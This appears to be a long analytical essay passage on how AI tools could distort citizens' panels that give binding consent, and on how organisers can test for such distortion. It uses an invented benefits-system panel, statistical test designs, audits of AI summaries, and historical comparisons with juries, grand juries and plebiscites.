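Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue for wider use of these tools. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members because facilitators, venues and payments are expensive. Software could moderate many conversations at once, summarise thousands of contributions and prompt people to reflect. The main expense of adding a participant would then be computing power, and the price of a given quality of AI has fallen about tenfold a year. Weinberg cites Fort Collins, Colorado, which used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land.

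AI does little to reduce the time people must give, which is the largest burden of deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants in such systems still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. On a panel of 60, automation would save the wages of about ten facilitators and some note-takers, but the city would still have to pay members for several weekends. The saving would be more useful if the city spent it on a second panel with a separate briefing.

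Chwalisz and colleagues worry that making the process easier with AI will weaken the skills that deliberation exercises. They count seven, from examining one's own beliefs to running a meeting, and argue that people lose them without practice. They judge a tool by whether people keep the ability once the tool is gone, as people trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. AI transcription and translation pass this test easily because they replace little of the deliberation, but using AI to sort the group's ideas does not. One facilitator called sorting "the heart of the process", and others noticed the energy in the room drop when AI took it over.

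The direct evidence for this is limited. In one experiment, ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading lowered people's performance once the help stopped, but few tools for deliberation have had a comparable test. One panel of 60 people also seems unlikely to do much for the civic skills of a whole city.

A more immediate reason to leave the sorting to members is that it helps them check the summary at a consent checkpoint. People who have spent an afternoon grouping their own remarks know which objections came up and how many people shared them, so they are likely to notice when a summary leaves one out. Members who are given a finished list of themes have much less to compare it with.

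The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to find agreement among things people have already said. They warn that AI may replace deliberation if it writes the agreement itself, and they recommend having people validate AI-generated content. The two camps disagree more over moderators. Enríquez and colleagues see automatic turn-taking as a protection for less assertive speakers, while Chwalisz and colleagues want more citizens to learn to run meetings themselves. For a panel with a veto, human facilitators are worth paying for, and software can privately remind them who has not spoken. Some newer tools try to teach facilitation skills, including one described in *Agora* (2026) that lets people practise finding consensus with AI characters based on real people's views.

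### Experiments with deliberate friction

Some designers make AI slower to use on purpose. Ohren and colleagues tried this in four workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in October and November 2024. About 70 people in all discussed how the European Union should help workers through the arrival of AI. To question a chatbot, participants had to agree on one question as a group. A facilitator typed it in and showed everyone the answer. The chatbot drew on 30 documents, which participants could inspect and select.

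Having to agree on a question made people discuss what they wanted to know before they looked for solutions. The system's answers read like bland policy papers, and people treated them as drafts to pick apart, asking what was missing. Participants in Kraków distrusted government documents, while those in Madrid were wary of news media. The system used a quiz to sort each person into one of eight types and adjusted its answers to match. Once participants could see the types, many objected that they were crude and divisive.

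These results come from facilitators' accounts and observers' notes, without a comparison group. The participants included policymakers, economics students and technology workers, and none of the groups were chosen by lottery. So the workshops show that the method can work, but not that it improves decisions. It is still cheap enough to adopt, since each table needs only one shared screen.

### How a conditional yes becomes a plain one

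Many panel members will end up agreeing only on certain conditions. An advisory assembly can still be useful if a summary obscures those conditions, because officials still have to decide what to do. At a consent checkpoint, however, the same summary can give the proposer permission that members never granted.

Suppose each of the ten tables sends one member to a drafting meeting, and the ten write down where they stand.

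| Member | Statement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Yes. My sister waited six weeks for her money. |
| 2 | Yes. It would wrongly refuse 400 fewer people a year. |
| 3 | Yes, if a caseworker decides every refusal. |
| 4 | Faster payments would be wonderful, but people with irregular earnings need a person to decide before they get a refusal. |
| 5 | Yes, provided the software never refuses anyone on its own. |
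| 6 | I want quicker payments. I'd vote no if the system can refuse people by itself. |
| 7 | Yes to automatic approvals. Leave refusals to the caseworkers. |
| 8 | Yes, if we vote again whenever the vendor changes the model. |
| 9 | No. My hours change every week, and only a person would understand that. |
| 10 | No. Hire more caseworkers. |

The department's AI might summarise them like this:

> Eight of the ten members support the system, citing faster payments and fewer mistakes. Members also want appropriate human oversight. Two would prefer to keep caseworkers.

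Another summary of the same statements could read:

> Two of the ten members support the system as proposed. Five would support it only if a caseworker decided refusals. Four of those five want this for all claimants, and one wants it for people with irregular earnings. Another member wants a new vote whenever the model changes. Two oppose the system.

If the ten are typical of the panel, the department's plan would get 48 votes based on the first summary and 12 based on the second. The ordinance requires 40. A version in which caseworkers decide every refusal would get about 42, assuming members 1 and 2 accept it, and adding a promise of a new vote would raise that to 48. So the residents would probably approve a system, but not the one the department proposed.

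The first summary could be produced without any bad intent. Six of the ten attach a condition, but they all word it differently, so a tool that groups similar remarks may produce several small clusters of conditions and one large cluster of support. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Weinberg describes the same fault in an imagined consultation on health care, where a summary turns disagreement over whether to fund rural clinics or city hospitals into agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure".

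The Habermas Machine would handle this better if its predictions were right. Given the candidate statements "Approve the system as proposed" and "Approve it only if a caseworker decides every refusal", members 3 to 7 would prefer the second. Members 9 and 10 want neither but would probably find the second less bad, so it would win by 7 to 3. But if the prediction model treated every "yes, if" as a yes, it would put members 1 to 8 behind the first statement, which would win by 8 to 2. Members could still object when they ranked the real statements or criticised the winner, but they have no such opportunity if an official simply asks a chatbot for a summary.

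Members will see the final text before they vote, but the five who want caseworkers to decide refusals may each believe that "appropriate human oversight" includes their condition. The department could later have one clerk approve refusals in bulk and claim that this meets the requirement. Members who voted for that phrase would not have understood what they were authorising.

The second summary could also mislead if the charity quoted only its first sentence. Whoever reports the panel's view should give the numbers of unconditional supporters, conditional supporters and opponents together.

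### Safeguards and what they cost

The most important safeguard is for members to write the final text. In the benefits panel, the ten drafters would do this over an extra day, and the other 50 would then propose changes. Members who write confidently will have more influence, and the text may be less clear, since outside judges found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer than those by human mediators. AI can still help once members have finished a draft, for instance by listing any conditions in the ten statements that the draft omits.

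Objections should go into the record in members' own words. If all 60 members write 50 words each, the record will be 3,000 words, or about six pages, short enough for anyone to read before the vote. Privacy is a bigger concern than length. A member who claims benefits may not want the department to read her views, and removing her name will not protect her if she describes her own case. Members should be able to choose which details the public version includes.

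Any five members should also have the right to attach a page that nobody else can edit. With 60 members, that allows at most twelve pages if nobody signs more than one. Opponents can use these minority reports in a later campaign, and members may be less willing to compromise. But the reports prevent the majority from describing the panel as united when it isn't.

Some sessions should take place without AI, ideally the first discussion and the drafting of the final text. Keeping AI out of the first discussion lets members hear one another's conditions before a model has sorted them. These sessions will need paid human facilitators and note-takers. Members who rely on captions or machine translation should still have them, because otherwise the rule would exclude the people AI helps most.

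Organisers who use AI to summarise can check its work with little effort. Weinberg wants participants to see how a tool categorised their contributions and to flag mistakes, which would take each panel member a few minutes. He also proposes independent tests of whether a tool preserves dissenting views as well as human summarisers do, and would bar any tool that fails. An editor could run a small version of this test in an afternoon by giving the tool invented statements with known conditions attached and counting how many of those conditions appear in the summary.

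Finally, the ballot can keep members' conditions from being dropped. The auditor holds a secret vote on two texts, the department's plan and a version with the members' conditions, and members vote yes or no on each. Before the vote, the department has to cost the conditions and agree to be bound by them if the second text passes. This makes a real concession to the department by giving it two chances of approval. But if the ten drafters are typical of the members, the department's own plan would fail with 12 votes and the conditional version would pass with 48.

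## Testing whether the decision was independent

Suppose the benefits panel approves the version with its own conditions by 48 votes to 12, and one of the 12 says that AI talked the others into it. The size of the majority doesn't show whether that is true, because large majorities are normal on such panels. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of lottery-chosen panels in which three quarters of the proposed policies won more than 90 percent agreement. Nobody can rerun the vote without AI, but organisers can run tests that come close if they plan them before the panel first meets.

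### Tests before the panel meets

The most useful test is done with people outside the panel. Researchers randomly assign residents to read either the AI-assisted briefing or one that people wrote from the same documents without AI, then ask them how they would vote. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the text. The same test works for a referendum leaflet.

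The briefing fails if the gap exceeds a limit that the organisers set in advance. However, a large gap could also arise because the human version is slanted or the AI version explains the plan better. Asking readers a few factual questions helps to distinguish these cases. If readers of the AI version are keener on the system but fewer of them know its error rate for people with irregular earnings, the AI version has probably obscured something. If more of them know it, the gap may reflect better understanding. A pass is weaker evidence than a fail, since two briefings that omit the same fact may produce no gap.

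Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes a different standard, which is that AI should influence people's views much as a Deliberative Poll on the same topic would. This standard sensibly allows for good information to change minds. However, few cities will have a poll on their own proposal to compare with, and a poll's organisers also choose what its participants read.

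Organisers should also ask the panel's AI to argue for the plan and then against it, with the same instructions and word limit. The AI fails the test if it refuses to argue one side, or argues it with more hedging or fewer checkable facts. One side may have better evidence, so testers can swap the caseworkers' error rates with the system's and repeat the test. If the stronger case doesn't switch sides too, the AI probably favours one side.

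Models answer differently each time, so testers can't conclude much from one attempt. They need about 73 attempts on each side to reliably tell a 5 percent refusal rate from a 20 percent one, and running them costs almost nothing. They also need the version that members will use, including any instructions the operator has added.

### How many people a test needs

Human readers cost more. For a yes-or-no question, the standard formula is:

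people in each group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who would vote yes after reading each briefing. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. With 5 percent significance, the test wrongly finds a difference one time in 20 when the briefings have the same effect. With 80 percent power, it detects a real difference of the chosen size four times in five. If support is 50 percent after one briefing and 60 percent after the other, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people in each group.

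The test needs fewer people if researchers ask for their opinions before they read anything. Much of the variation in final answers comes from differences in people's starting views, and researchers can subtract the part that the first answer predicts. If the correlation between first and final answers is r, the test needs 1 − r² times as many people as it would without the first question. With a correlation of 0.7, it needs 51 percent as many.

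| Gap in support, starting from 50% | People per group, asked only afterwards | Also asked before, correlation 0.5 | Also asked before, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,560 | 1,170 | 800 |
| 7 points | 790 | 600 | 400 |
| 10 points | 385 | 290 | 200 |
| 20 points | 90 | 70 | 45 |

A 10-point target may be too lax for a briefing. Persuasion experiments suggest that a one-sided briefing would move a panel by 2 to 7 points. Detecting even a 7-point effect takes about 800 readers in all, even with a good opening question. Paying each reader $10 would cost the city $8,000.

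A test that finds equal support in the two groups does not rule out an effect. With 385 people in each group and no opening question, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, which is about four votes on a panel of 60.

A panel is far too small to run this test on itself. If organisers split 100 members in half and gave each half a different briefing, they could reliably detect only differences of about 28 points. They would miss a real 10-point effect about five times in six. If they also asked members for their views at the start and adjusted for the answers, a correlation of 0.7 between opening and final views would lower the 28 points to 20, which is still larger than most plausible effects. For the 60-person benefits panel, split the same way, the figures are 36 points without the opening question and 26 with it.

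Deliberation itself may make the opening question less useful. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) compares two large online Deliberative Polls, covering 32 countries, with control groups that only answered the surveys. On 97 percent of opinion questions in one poll and 93 percent in the other, people's views before and after were less closely related among those who deliberated than in the control groups. A correlation of 0.7 may be realistic for people who spend half an hour with a briefing but too optimistic for those who spend six weeks on a panel.

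### Tests while the panel is meeting

Members should privately record their opinions at the start, after the briefing, after the witnesses, after the discussion and at the vote. A large shift just after members start using a chatbot, with no new evidence to explain it, would be a warning sign. The testers should keep these records sealed until after the vote, because a proposer who saw them would know which members to try to persuade.

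Large early shifts can also be innocent. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) followed three Scottish citizens' juries on windfarms, with 47 members in all, and surveyed them at four points. All three juries had the same format and facilitators, and the Helensburgh and Aberfeldy juries also heard the same witnesses. On a scale from −12 to 12, support for wind power fell by 7 points in Helensburgh on the day of the evidence and by about 1 in Aberfeldy. It ended at −8.2 in Helensburgh and 2.3 in Aberfeldy.

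Local circumstances and the juries' different starting views are a likelier explanation for the Helensburgh figures than tampering, though someone who saw only those figures might suspect it. A developer was considering a windfarm near Helensburgh, while Aberfeldy already had one nearby. Opinion surveys can show when members changed their minds, but the testers still have to find out why.

A control group helps to rule out causes outside the panel, such as a news story about benefits. Its members answer the same surveys on the same dates but do not attend. Deliberative Polls often have one. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado in October 2025, and compared both groups with control groups. Stanford CDDRL, a centre for research on democracy, summarises an earlier experiment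 in which participants became more supportive of public bodies using AI in decisions after learning how they might use it. So a rise in support for the benefits system would not by itself be evidence of manipulation.

A control group can also separate the effect of reading from that of discussion. According to Thompson and colleagues, researchers in Ireland gave one group the same information packs as a 2011 panel but held no meetings for it, and that group's opinions changed less. Because the benefits panel has only 60 members and no opening survey, a comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, however large the control group.

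Members' answers may also become more alike, which could mean that everyone relies on one source. But *Beyond Polarization* reports that opinions also converged consistently in the control groups, whose members only filled in surveys.

Just before the vote, each member should write down the strongest case against their intended vote. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter version, the "ideological Turing test", in which people try to state an opponent's view so well that judges can't tell them from a real opponent. For a panel, it is enough for two scorers who don't know how anyone voted to check each answer against the briefing's list of essential facts. Members write in the meeting room without their phones, since a chatbot could otherwise do the exercise for them.

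It would be worrying if most of the 48 yes voters failed to mention people with irregular earnings while the 12 opponents could easily explain the case for faster payments. Some members will leave out the other side's case for innocent reasons. They may write poorly, which is a reason to let people answer aloud, or they may know the objection and think it too weak to include. Identical phrases in many answers could come from a chatbot or from the printed briefing.

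### Repeating the decision with a second panel

After the vote, the city can put the same question to a second panel that works without AI. If that panel rejects the plan, the cause may be the AI or chance differences in who was selected. Even if residents would vote the same way under either process, two panels of 60 would differ by ten votes or more about one time in 20. After a first vote of 48, a second panel could give the plan 39 votes, one too few to approve it, and this would not be much evidence that the AI had changed the result.

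Mock juries show how often groups that have seen the same evidence reach different outcomes. British law generally forbids researchers to ask real jurors how they deliberated, so the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* used 64 mock juries. Of the 32 that watched a film of the same rape trial, 4 convicted, 24 acquitted and 4 could not agree. Two of those juries picked at random would have reached the same outcome 58 percent of the time. The researchers deliberately made the evidence finely balanced and varied the juries' size and voting rules, so juries in ordinary trials probably agree with one another more often.

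Much of the disagreement depended on who happened to be on each jury. Of the 32 juries in the study that decided by simple majority, 30 returned the verdict that most of their members had favoured before they talked. There is less evidence about lottery-chosen panels. According to *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024), whether their decisions match what the wider population would prefer is still largely unexplored.

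A proper test of AI's effect would need many panels, because people who deliberate together influence one another, so their answers are less independent. Statisticians multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the group's size and ρ measures how alike its members' answers have become. If ρ is 0.05 in panels of 60, the multiplier is almost 4, and detecting a 10-point difference would take about 26 panels with AI and 26 without. A national research programme could run that many, though a city couldn't for a single decision. ABA Journal's *Jurors are as attentive, engaged during online proceedings as those in courtroom* describes a study that used 54 mock juries to compare online with in-person deliberation.

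Asking the first panel to decide again would be cheaper but less informative. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened online juries on similar cases and changed members' pseudonyms so that they didn't recognise one another. The juries were as consistent as individuals, but partly because discussion strengthened their initial majority. A panel swayed by a chatbot might repeat its decision just as consistently.

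Running two panels is therefore more useful for getting a second opinion than for measuring AI's influence. Recruiting the second panel need not take long. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) notes that some organisers already select an entire duplicate panel as substitutes and pay them to attend the first day. To serve as a test, the duplicates would have to skip that day so that they don't hear the same presentations.

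The closest real precedent is a pair of panels on local climate action in Ravensthorpe, in northern England, described in *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026). In April 2026, 15 residents used an AI assistant in their panel, a week after 14 others had followed the same programme without one. Two council officers and a researcher scored the panels' 42 proposals without knowing which panel had written them, and rated the AI-assisted ones about 37 percent higher on average.

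This is weak evidence even about quality, because the researchers did not assign people at random and the 42 proposals came from only six tables. It also doesn't show that the AI didn't influence residents' judgement. The assistant drew partly on council reports and policies, so it may have brought the proposals closer to what council officers already favoured. That would be helpful in a consultation, but at a consent checkpoint it is one of the things to test for. More reassuringly, the two panels' proposals covered the same range of topics.

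### Reviewing logs and sources

If the organisers supply the AI, they can log every question, answer and source. A reviewer checks the logs for false statements that later appear in members' reasons, sources that all favour one side, and answers that differ according to who asked. Members' private chats on their own phones should stay outside the review. Members need to know about the logging in advance, and only the reviewer should have access to the logs, or members may stop asking the questions they most need answered.

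The Ravensthorpe study shows how hard such logs are to interpret. Residents asked how climate change would affect their area. The assistant called Ravensthorpe a suburb and later a rural area, and listed flooding, wildfires and changes to growing seasons among the risks. While writing their notes, the residents talked about river flooding and crops. One resident had not known about the flood risk, so the assistant had provided useful information, but the concern about crops may have come from its confused description of the area. In a log, both concerns would look like AI influence.

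A reviewer can test where a sentence in an AI summary came from by removing one source and having the model write the summary again. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* includes this "knockout" test in its proposed design. If the claim "outperforms caseworkers for all groups" disappears whenever the vendor's reports are removed, it probably came from those reports. But the model may drop the sentence by chance, so the reviewer should first regenerate the summary several times with nothing removed.

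An audit can also show whose views a summary has lost. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examined Canada's consultation on its AI strategy, in which officials processed the responses using language models with human review. The audit scored each of 5,253 responses on two topics by how close its meaning was to the nearest sentence of the official summary. Six randomly chosen responses represented the participants 8 to 9 percent better than the six-sentence official summary did. Mahajan classed about 16 percent of participants as excluded.

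That last figure is less alarming than it sounds because Mahajan counted people as excluded if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average, as about 16 percent of people do on any bell curve. The random responses may also have scored well because members of the public write more like one another than like officials. The differences between groups are harder to explain. On public trust, 88 percent of those who distrusted technology and its oversight counted as excluded, but nobody in the group that wrote about building trust did. Not all critics were left out, though, as fewer than 1 percent of the group that was sceptical of AI in education counted as excluded.

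As of December 2026, there appears to be no published independent audit of whether an AI tool changed the decision of a lottery-chosen panel. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, had the records for a partial audit. They gave a jury of about 20 Brussels residents AI-generated images, surveyed the jurors before and after, and kept 24 hours of transcripts. But they used these records to study how the jury's format shaped its reasoning, and with only one jury, they had no AI-free group for comparison. The jury was also purely consultative, with no power to refuse anything.

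### Who should run the tests

In the invented city, the auditor's editors wrote the briefing's common facts, so the auditor should not also judge whether the briefing was fair. Self-assessment is common even where the method is good. For example, Britain's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute developed an AI tool that sorts consultation responses, and they also evaluated it themselves, using a blind comparison with human analysts.

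Members' complaints are useful evidence, but they can't replace a test. Equality by Lot's *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018) quotes a South Australian juror who felt the organisers wanted a yes and took every chance to push for it. The juror adds that the pushing made the jury suspicious, and about two thirds of the jury rejected the nuclear waste plan. A biased process therefore does not always produce the result its organisers want.

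Kyi and colleagues suggest that data protection authorities could run assemblies on data use. A similar regulator, or a university team that both the department and the charity accept, could test the benefits panel. The city should pay the testers in full before they report. The testers should publish their methods before the panel meets and their anonymised data afterwards.

The testers should also publish a plan in advance that names the one or two tests that count most. If they ran six independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a sound process would fail at least one of them 26 percent of the time. Without the plan, the losing side could look for a test that the panel had failed.

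### What should follow a failure

A correction is enough if the fault is a specific factual error and the members have not yet voted. The ordinance already gives them a week with the corrected figure, and the testers should then survey their opinions again. For faults in a summary, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes letting each participant challenge up to three clauses a round, with extra challenges for people whose views are under-represented.

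If members have spent weeks with a slanted chatbot, one correction can't undo everything it told them. A fresh panel with different material is then better than asking the original members to start again, since those in the early majority may have become set in their views. A new panel means another set of payments and perhaps three months' delay, so some claimants wait longer for their money.

Annulment is for serious faults that come to light after the vote and could have changed the result. Suppose someone discovers that the briefing left out a warning. The testers give the original text to about 385 residents and the corrected text to as many others. They find that the omission raised support by 10 points, with a margin of error that runs from 3 to 17 points. On a panel of 60, that is between two and ten votes, most likely six. The plan passed with 48 votes and needed 40, so it would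 probably have passed anyway, but a fresh panel should confirm it. If it had passed with 42, the city should annul the approval. As in the Swiss tax case, nobody should have to prove that the error decided the vote.

The same rule should apply to refusals, because opponents can also mislead a panel. The ordinance should delay the system's start until the tests are complete, and the department should keep enough caseworkers until then, so that annulling an approval remains practical.

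Some faults, particularly small ones, will escape every test, which is the best argument for letting consent expire. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) mentions decisions that bind for two years, or until a condition is met, such as an AI model passing a particular benchmark. For the benefits system, approval could lapse after two years or when the vendor replaces the model, whichever comes first. The next panel would have two years of real refusals and appeals to examine, including perhaps 2,000 claims from people with irregular earnings, whereas the first panel had an audit of a few hundred.

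## Keeping the checkpoint in force over the years

If approval of the benefits system lapses after two years, the invented city has to convene another panel, and by then the welfare department may have little patience for one. The council could repeal the ordinance, but in the past governments have more often left such checkpoints in law and reduced how frequently they had to use them.

### Plea bargaining and the American jury

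The US constitution has guaranteed juries in criminal trials since the eighteenth century, yet few defendants now face a jury. In *The Vanishing Trial* (2004), the legal scholar Marc Galanter found that the share of federal criminal cases ending in a trial, with or without a jury, fell from 15 percent in 1962 to under 5 percent in 2002. The Pew Research Center counted 71,954 federal defendants in fiscal year 2022. About 90 percent pleaded guilty, 8 percent had their cases dismissed and 2 percent went to trial, where 290 people were acquitted.

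Prosecutors get most of these pleas by offering a lighter sentence to defendants who give up their trial. In the 1970s Paul Hayes, a Kentucky man accused of passing a forged cheque for $88.30, turned down an offer of five years. The prosecutor then charged him as a habitual offender, as he had threatened, and Hayes received a mandatory life sentence. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978).

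Suppose a defendant has a 40 percent chance of being convicted by a jury and would then serve ten years. His expected sentence at trial is four years, so an offer of two years is tempting even if he is innocent. If the prosecutor can raise the sentence after trial to 30 years, the same offer is tempting even when the chance of conviction is only 10 percent, because the expected sentence is three years. Defenders of plea bargaining argue that juries influence even the cases they never hear, since both sides bargain based on what a jury would probably do. But the longer the sentence a defendant risks by going to trial, the less protection he gets from the chance that a jury would acquit him.

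In *Torture and Plea Bargaining* (1978), the legal historian John Langbein blamed the trial's own safeguards for the rise of plea bargaining. London's main criminal court could get through a dozen or more felony trials a day in the early eighteenth century. Lawyers and rules of evidence later made trials fairer, but also too slow for routine cases, so prosecutors looked for a way round them. The same could happen to a panel with rival briefings, independent tests and perhaps a duplicate panel, because each safeguard gives the department another reason to avoid the panel altogether. The city would do better to keep the full procedure for a few large decisions and use a lighter one for the rest.

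The welfare department could also copy the plea bargain quite closely by letting each claimant choose between a decision by AI in two days and one by a caseworker in six weeks. Most people who need money would choose the AI. The department could then cut caseworkers because so few claimants wanted them, which would make the wait even longer. The AI system would be in use with every claimant's agreement but without a vote by the panel. The ordinance should therefore count voluntary schemes and pilots as starting the system.

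### How English civil juries disappeared

Parliament and the judges reduced the role of English civil juries one category at a time. In 1854 Parliament let parties in the common-law courts agree to trial without a jury. In 1933 it limited the right to a civil jury to a few kinds of claim, including fraud, libel and false imprisonment. Judges could still order jury trials in other cases, but in *Ward v James* (1965) the Court of Appeal discouraged them from using juries in ordinary injury claims, partly because juries' awards varied so much. The Defamation Act 2013 ended the presumption in favour of a jury in libel cases.

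The House of Lords Library notes that most civil trials now have no jury. No government had to defend abolishing the civil jury as a whole, and each step in its decline affected too few people to provoke a large campaign.

Other countries moved faster. According to the Library, Germany abolished jury trials by emergency decree in 1924, mainly to save money, and now tries most criminal cases before mixed panels of professional and lay judges. In 2017 Norway replaced the juries that heard criminal appeals with tribunals of two professional and five lay judges. Laypeople still vote in such courts, but they deliberate with professionals. Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel (1972) found that German lay judges changed the verdict by disagreeing in fewer than 2 percent of cases. The professionals may have been right, or the lay judges may have found them hard to contradict. A citizens' panel that discusses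 a proposal with an AI expert at every table could have the same difficulty.

### The British jury plan of 2025 and 2026

The latest attempt to narrow a jury's role began with a backlog in the Crown Court, which holds jury trials in England and Wales. Nearly 81,000 cases were waiting at the end of June 2026, almost double the number in 2020, according to Reuters' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026). Victims, witnesses and defendants often wait years.

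The dispute concerned "either-way" offences, which magistrates or the Crown Court can try. Magistrates are mostly trained volunteers who sit without a jury. They send a case to the Crown Court if it is unusually complex or may deserve a longer sentence than they can impose. Otherwise the defendant can choose a jury trial, as the Criminal Bar Association's *The Nutshell Guide to the Courts and Tribunals Bill 2026* (2026) explains.

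Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge whom the government asked to review the courts, recommended in July 2025 that a judge and two magistrates replace the jury where the likely sentence was three years or less. David Lammy, then justice secretary, went further that December, proposing a judge alone. He called defendants' right to choose a jury "a peculiar way to run a public service", the Law Gazette reported. The government announcement *'Swift and fair' plan to get justice for victims* said that about a quarter of the cases waiting for a jury would go to a judge instead.

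The strongest argument for the plan was speed. Lord Burnett, a former head of the judiciary, told MPs that the time saving in less serious cases would be "enormous", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. But the Law Gazette reported a published estimate that a trial by judge alone would take 20 percent less time. If the quarter of cases moved to a judge alone were as long as the others, the courts would save about 5 percent of their trial time. That could still matter, since a small change in capacity can decide whether a queue grows or shrinks. More than 3,200 lawyers and retired judges signed an open letter calling the gain negligible. About 40 MPs from the governing Labour Party had already told the prime minister they would not support the plan.

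Soon after Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, the government announced on 4 October 2026 that it would drop the three-year plan. The House of Commons passed the bill without it on 13 October. The government paid for more court time and kept the rest of the bill, but no single measure replaced the plan. *Government's Criminal Court Reforms* (2026), by JUSTICE, a law-reform charity that opposes the remaining limits on juries, describes the rest of the bill in detail.

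| Likely sentence for an either-way offence | Existing law | Original bill | Bill after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | Magistrates, unless the defendant chooses a jury | Magistrates | Magistrates |
| 12 to 18 months | Jury | Magistrates | Magistrates |
| 18 months to 3 years | Jury | Judge alone | Jury, or magistrates up to 2 years if ministers raise the limit |
| Over 3 years | Jury | Jury | Jury |

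Magistrates can still send a complex case to the Crown Court, and a judge alone would try long, technical fraud cases. The bill also replaces the automatic right to appeal from magistrates with a requirement to get permission.

The backlash therefore saved juries for the middle group of cases but left defendants in lesser cases with no right to choose one. Andrew Thomas, who chairs the Criminal Bar Association, welcomed the retreat but told Reuters that "a severe threat to our trial by jury remains". The bill ends the right to choose a jury for all either-way offences, whereas Leveson had recommended ending it only for those with a maximum sentence of two years or less.

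The loss of jury trials would affect black defendants more than white defendants. In 2022, 26 percent of black defendants chose the Crown Court, against 15 percent of white defendants, according to Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have ‘far-reaching’ effect on race relations, MPs warn*. Parallel Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records that in April the Green MP Siân Berry cited the government's assessment that jury trials would fall by half. The October retreat should make the fall smaller.

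The new boundary will also be easier to move. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) says ministers could vary the magistrates' limit in six-month steps by secondary legislation, which gets much less debate than a bill. Magistrates may also not have the capacity for the extra work. There were about 15,000 of them in 2025, and the government wants 21,000 by 2028–29. A committee of MPs called that target unrealistic, according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*. The ministry replied that it was on track, having appointed 655 magistrates between April and June 2026, compared with 384 in the same months of 2025.

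The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Lords had debated amendments at report stage on 1 December, according to the UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), so the bill's remaining measures could still change.

### Grand juries and what a low refusal rate means

A checkpoint can also stay in use but almost never block anything. The usual example is the American federal grand jury, in which 16 to 23 citizens decide whether a prosecutor has enough evidence to charge someone with a serious crime. At least 12 must agree to bring the charge. In 2010, federal grand juries reportedly refused to charge in 11 of about 162,000 cases.

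That figure overstates their compliance, because the 162,000 included minor cases that never needed a grand jury. Refusals to indict were still extremely rare, partly because grand jurors apply a lower standard of proof than a trial jury and usually hear only the prosecution, with no judge or defence lawyer in the room. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Williams* (1992) that federal courts could not require prosecutors to show grand jurors evidence that favoured the suspect.

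A low refusal rate has at least two explanations. Grand jurors may approve whatever they see, or prosecutors may drop weak cases because they expect a refusal. If jurors approve every good case, then:

refusal rate = share of proposals that are bad × chance that the body refuses a bad one

The refusal rate alone doesn't show how well a checkpoint works. A body that refuses 1 percent of proposals might be catching every bad one, or 20 percent might be bad and the body might be catching only one in 20 of those.

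In August 2025 President Donald Trump sent federal agents and troops into Washington, and federal prosecutors there began seeking heavier charges. Grand juries refused three times to indict Sidney Reid, whom prosecutors accused of assaulting an FBI agent. Another refused to indict Sean Dunn, who had thrown a sandwich at a border officer. Federal grand juries could therefore still refuse when prosecutors changed their behaviour, even after decades of very rarely doing so. These refusals do not prove that grand juries caught bad cases in earlier years, when prosecutors were less aggressive and the public paid less attention.

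Prosecutors then charged both defendants with misdemeanours, which need no grand jury, and trial juries acquitted them. Grand juries in colonial New York similarly refused to indict the printer John Peter Zenger for libel. The attorney general prosecuted him anyway, and a trial jury acquitted him in 1735. In each case, trial jurors provided a second lay check after prosecutors bypassed the grand jury.

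A city with one or two panels a year makes too few decisions for the refusal rate to be very informative. A panel process that would refuse 45 percent of proposals still has a 5 percent chance of approving five in a row, and one that would refuse 26 percent has the same chance of approving ten in a row. The city can get better evidence by checking what the department withdrew or changed before a vote, and by giving a sample of approved proposals to fresh panels with new evidence. It could also give some practice panels an old proposal with a serious known fault, after telling all members that the exercise might contain one.

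### Rulers who choose the question and the date

Rulers have often asked for popular consent to decisions they had already made. Napoleon Bonaparte's constitution took effect in December 1799, but the government did not announce the result of the plebiscite on it until February 1800. The official count was about 3 million votes in favour and 1,562 against, but the historian Claude Langlois later showed from the archives that officials had roughly doubled the yes vote. In 1938 Hitler asked Austrians to approve union with Germany four weeks after German troops marched in. The circle for "yes" on the ballot was much larger than the one for "no", and the official result was over 99 percent in favour.

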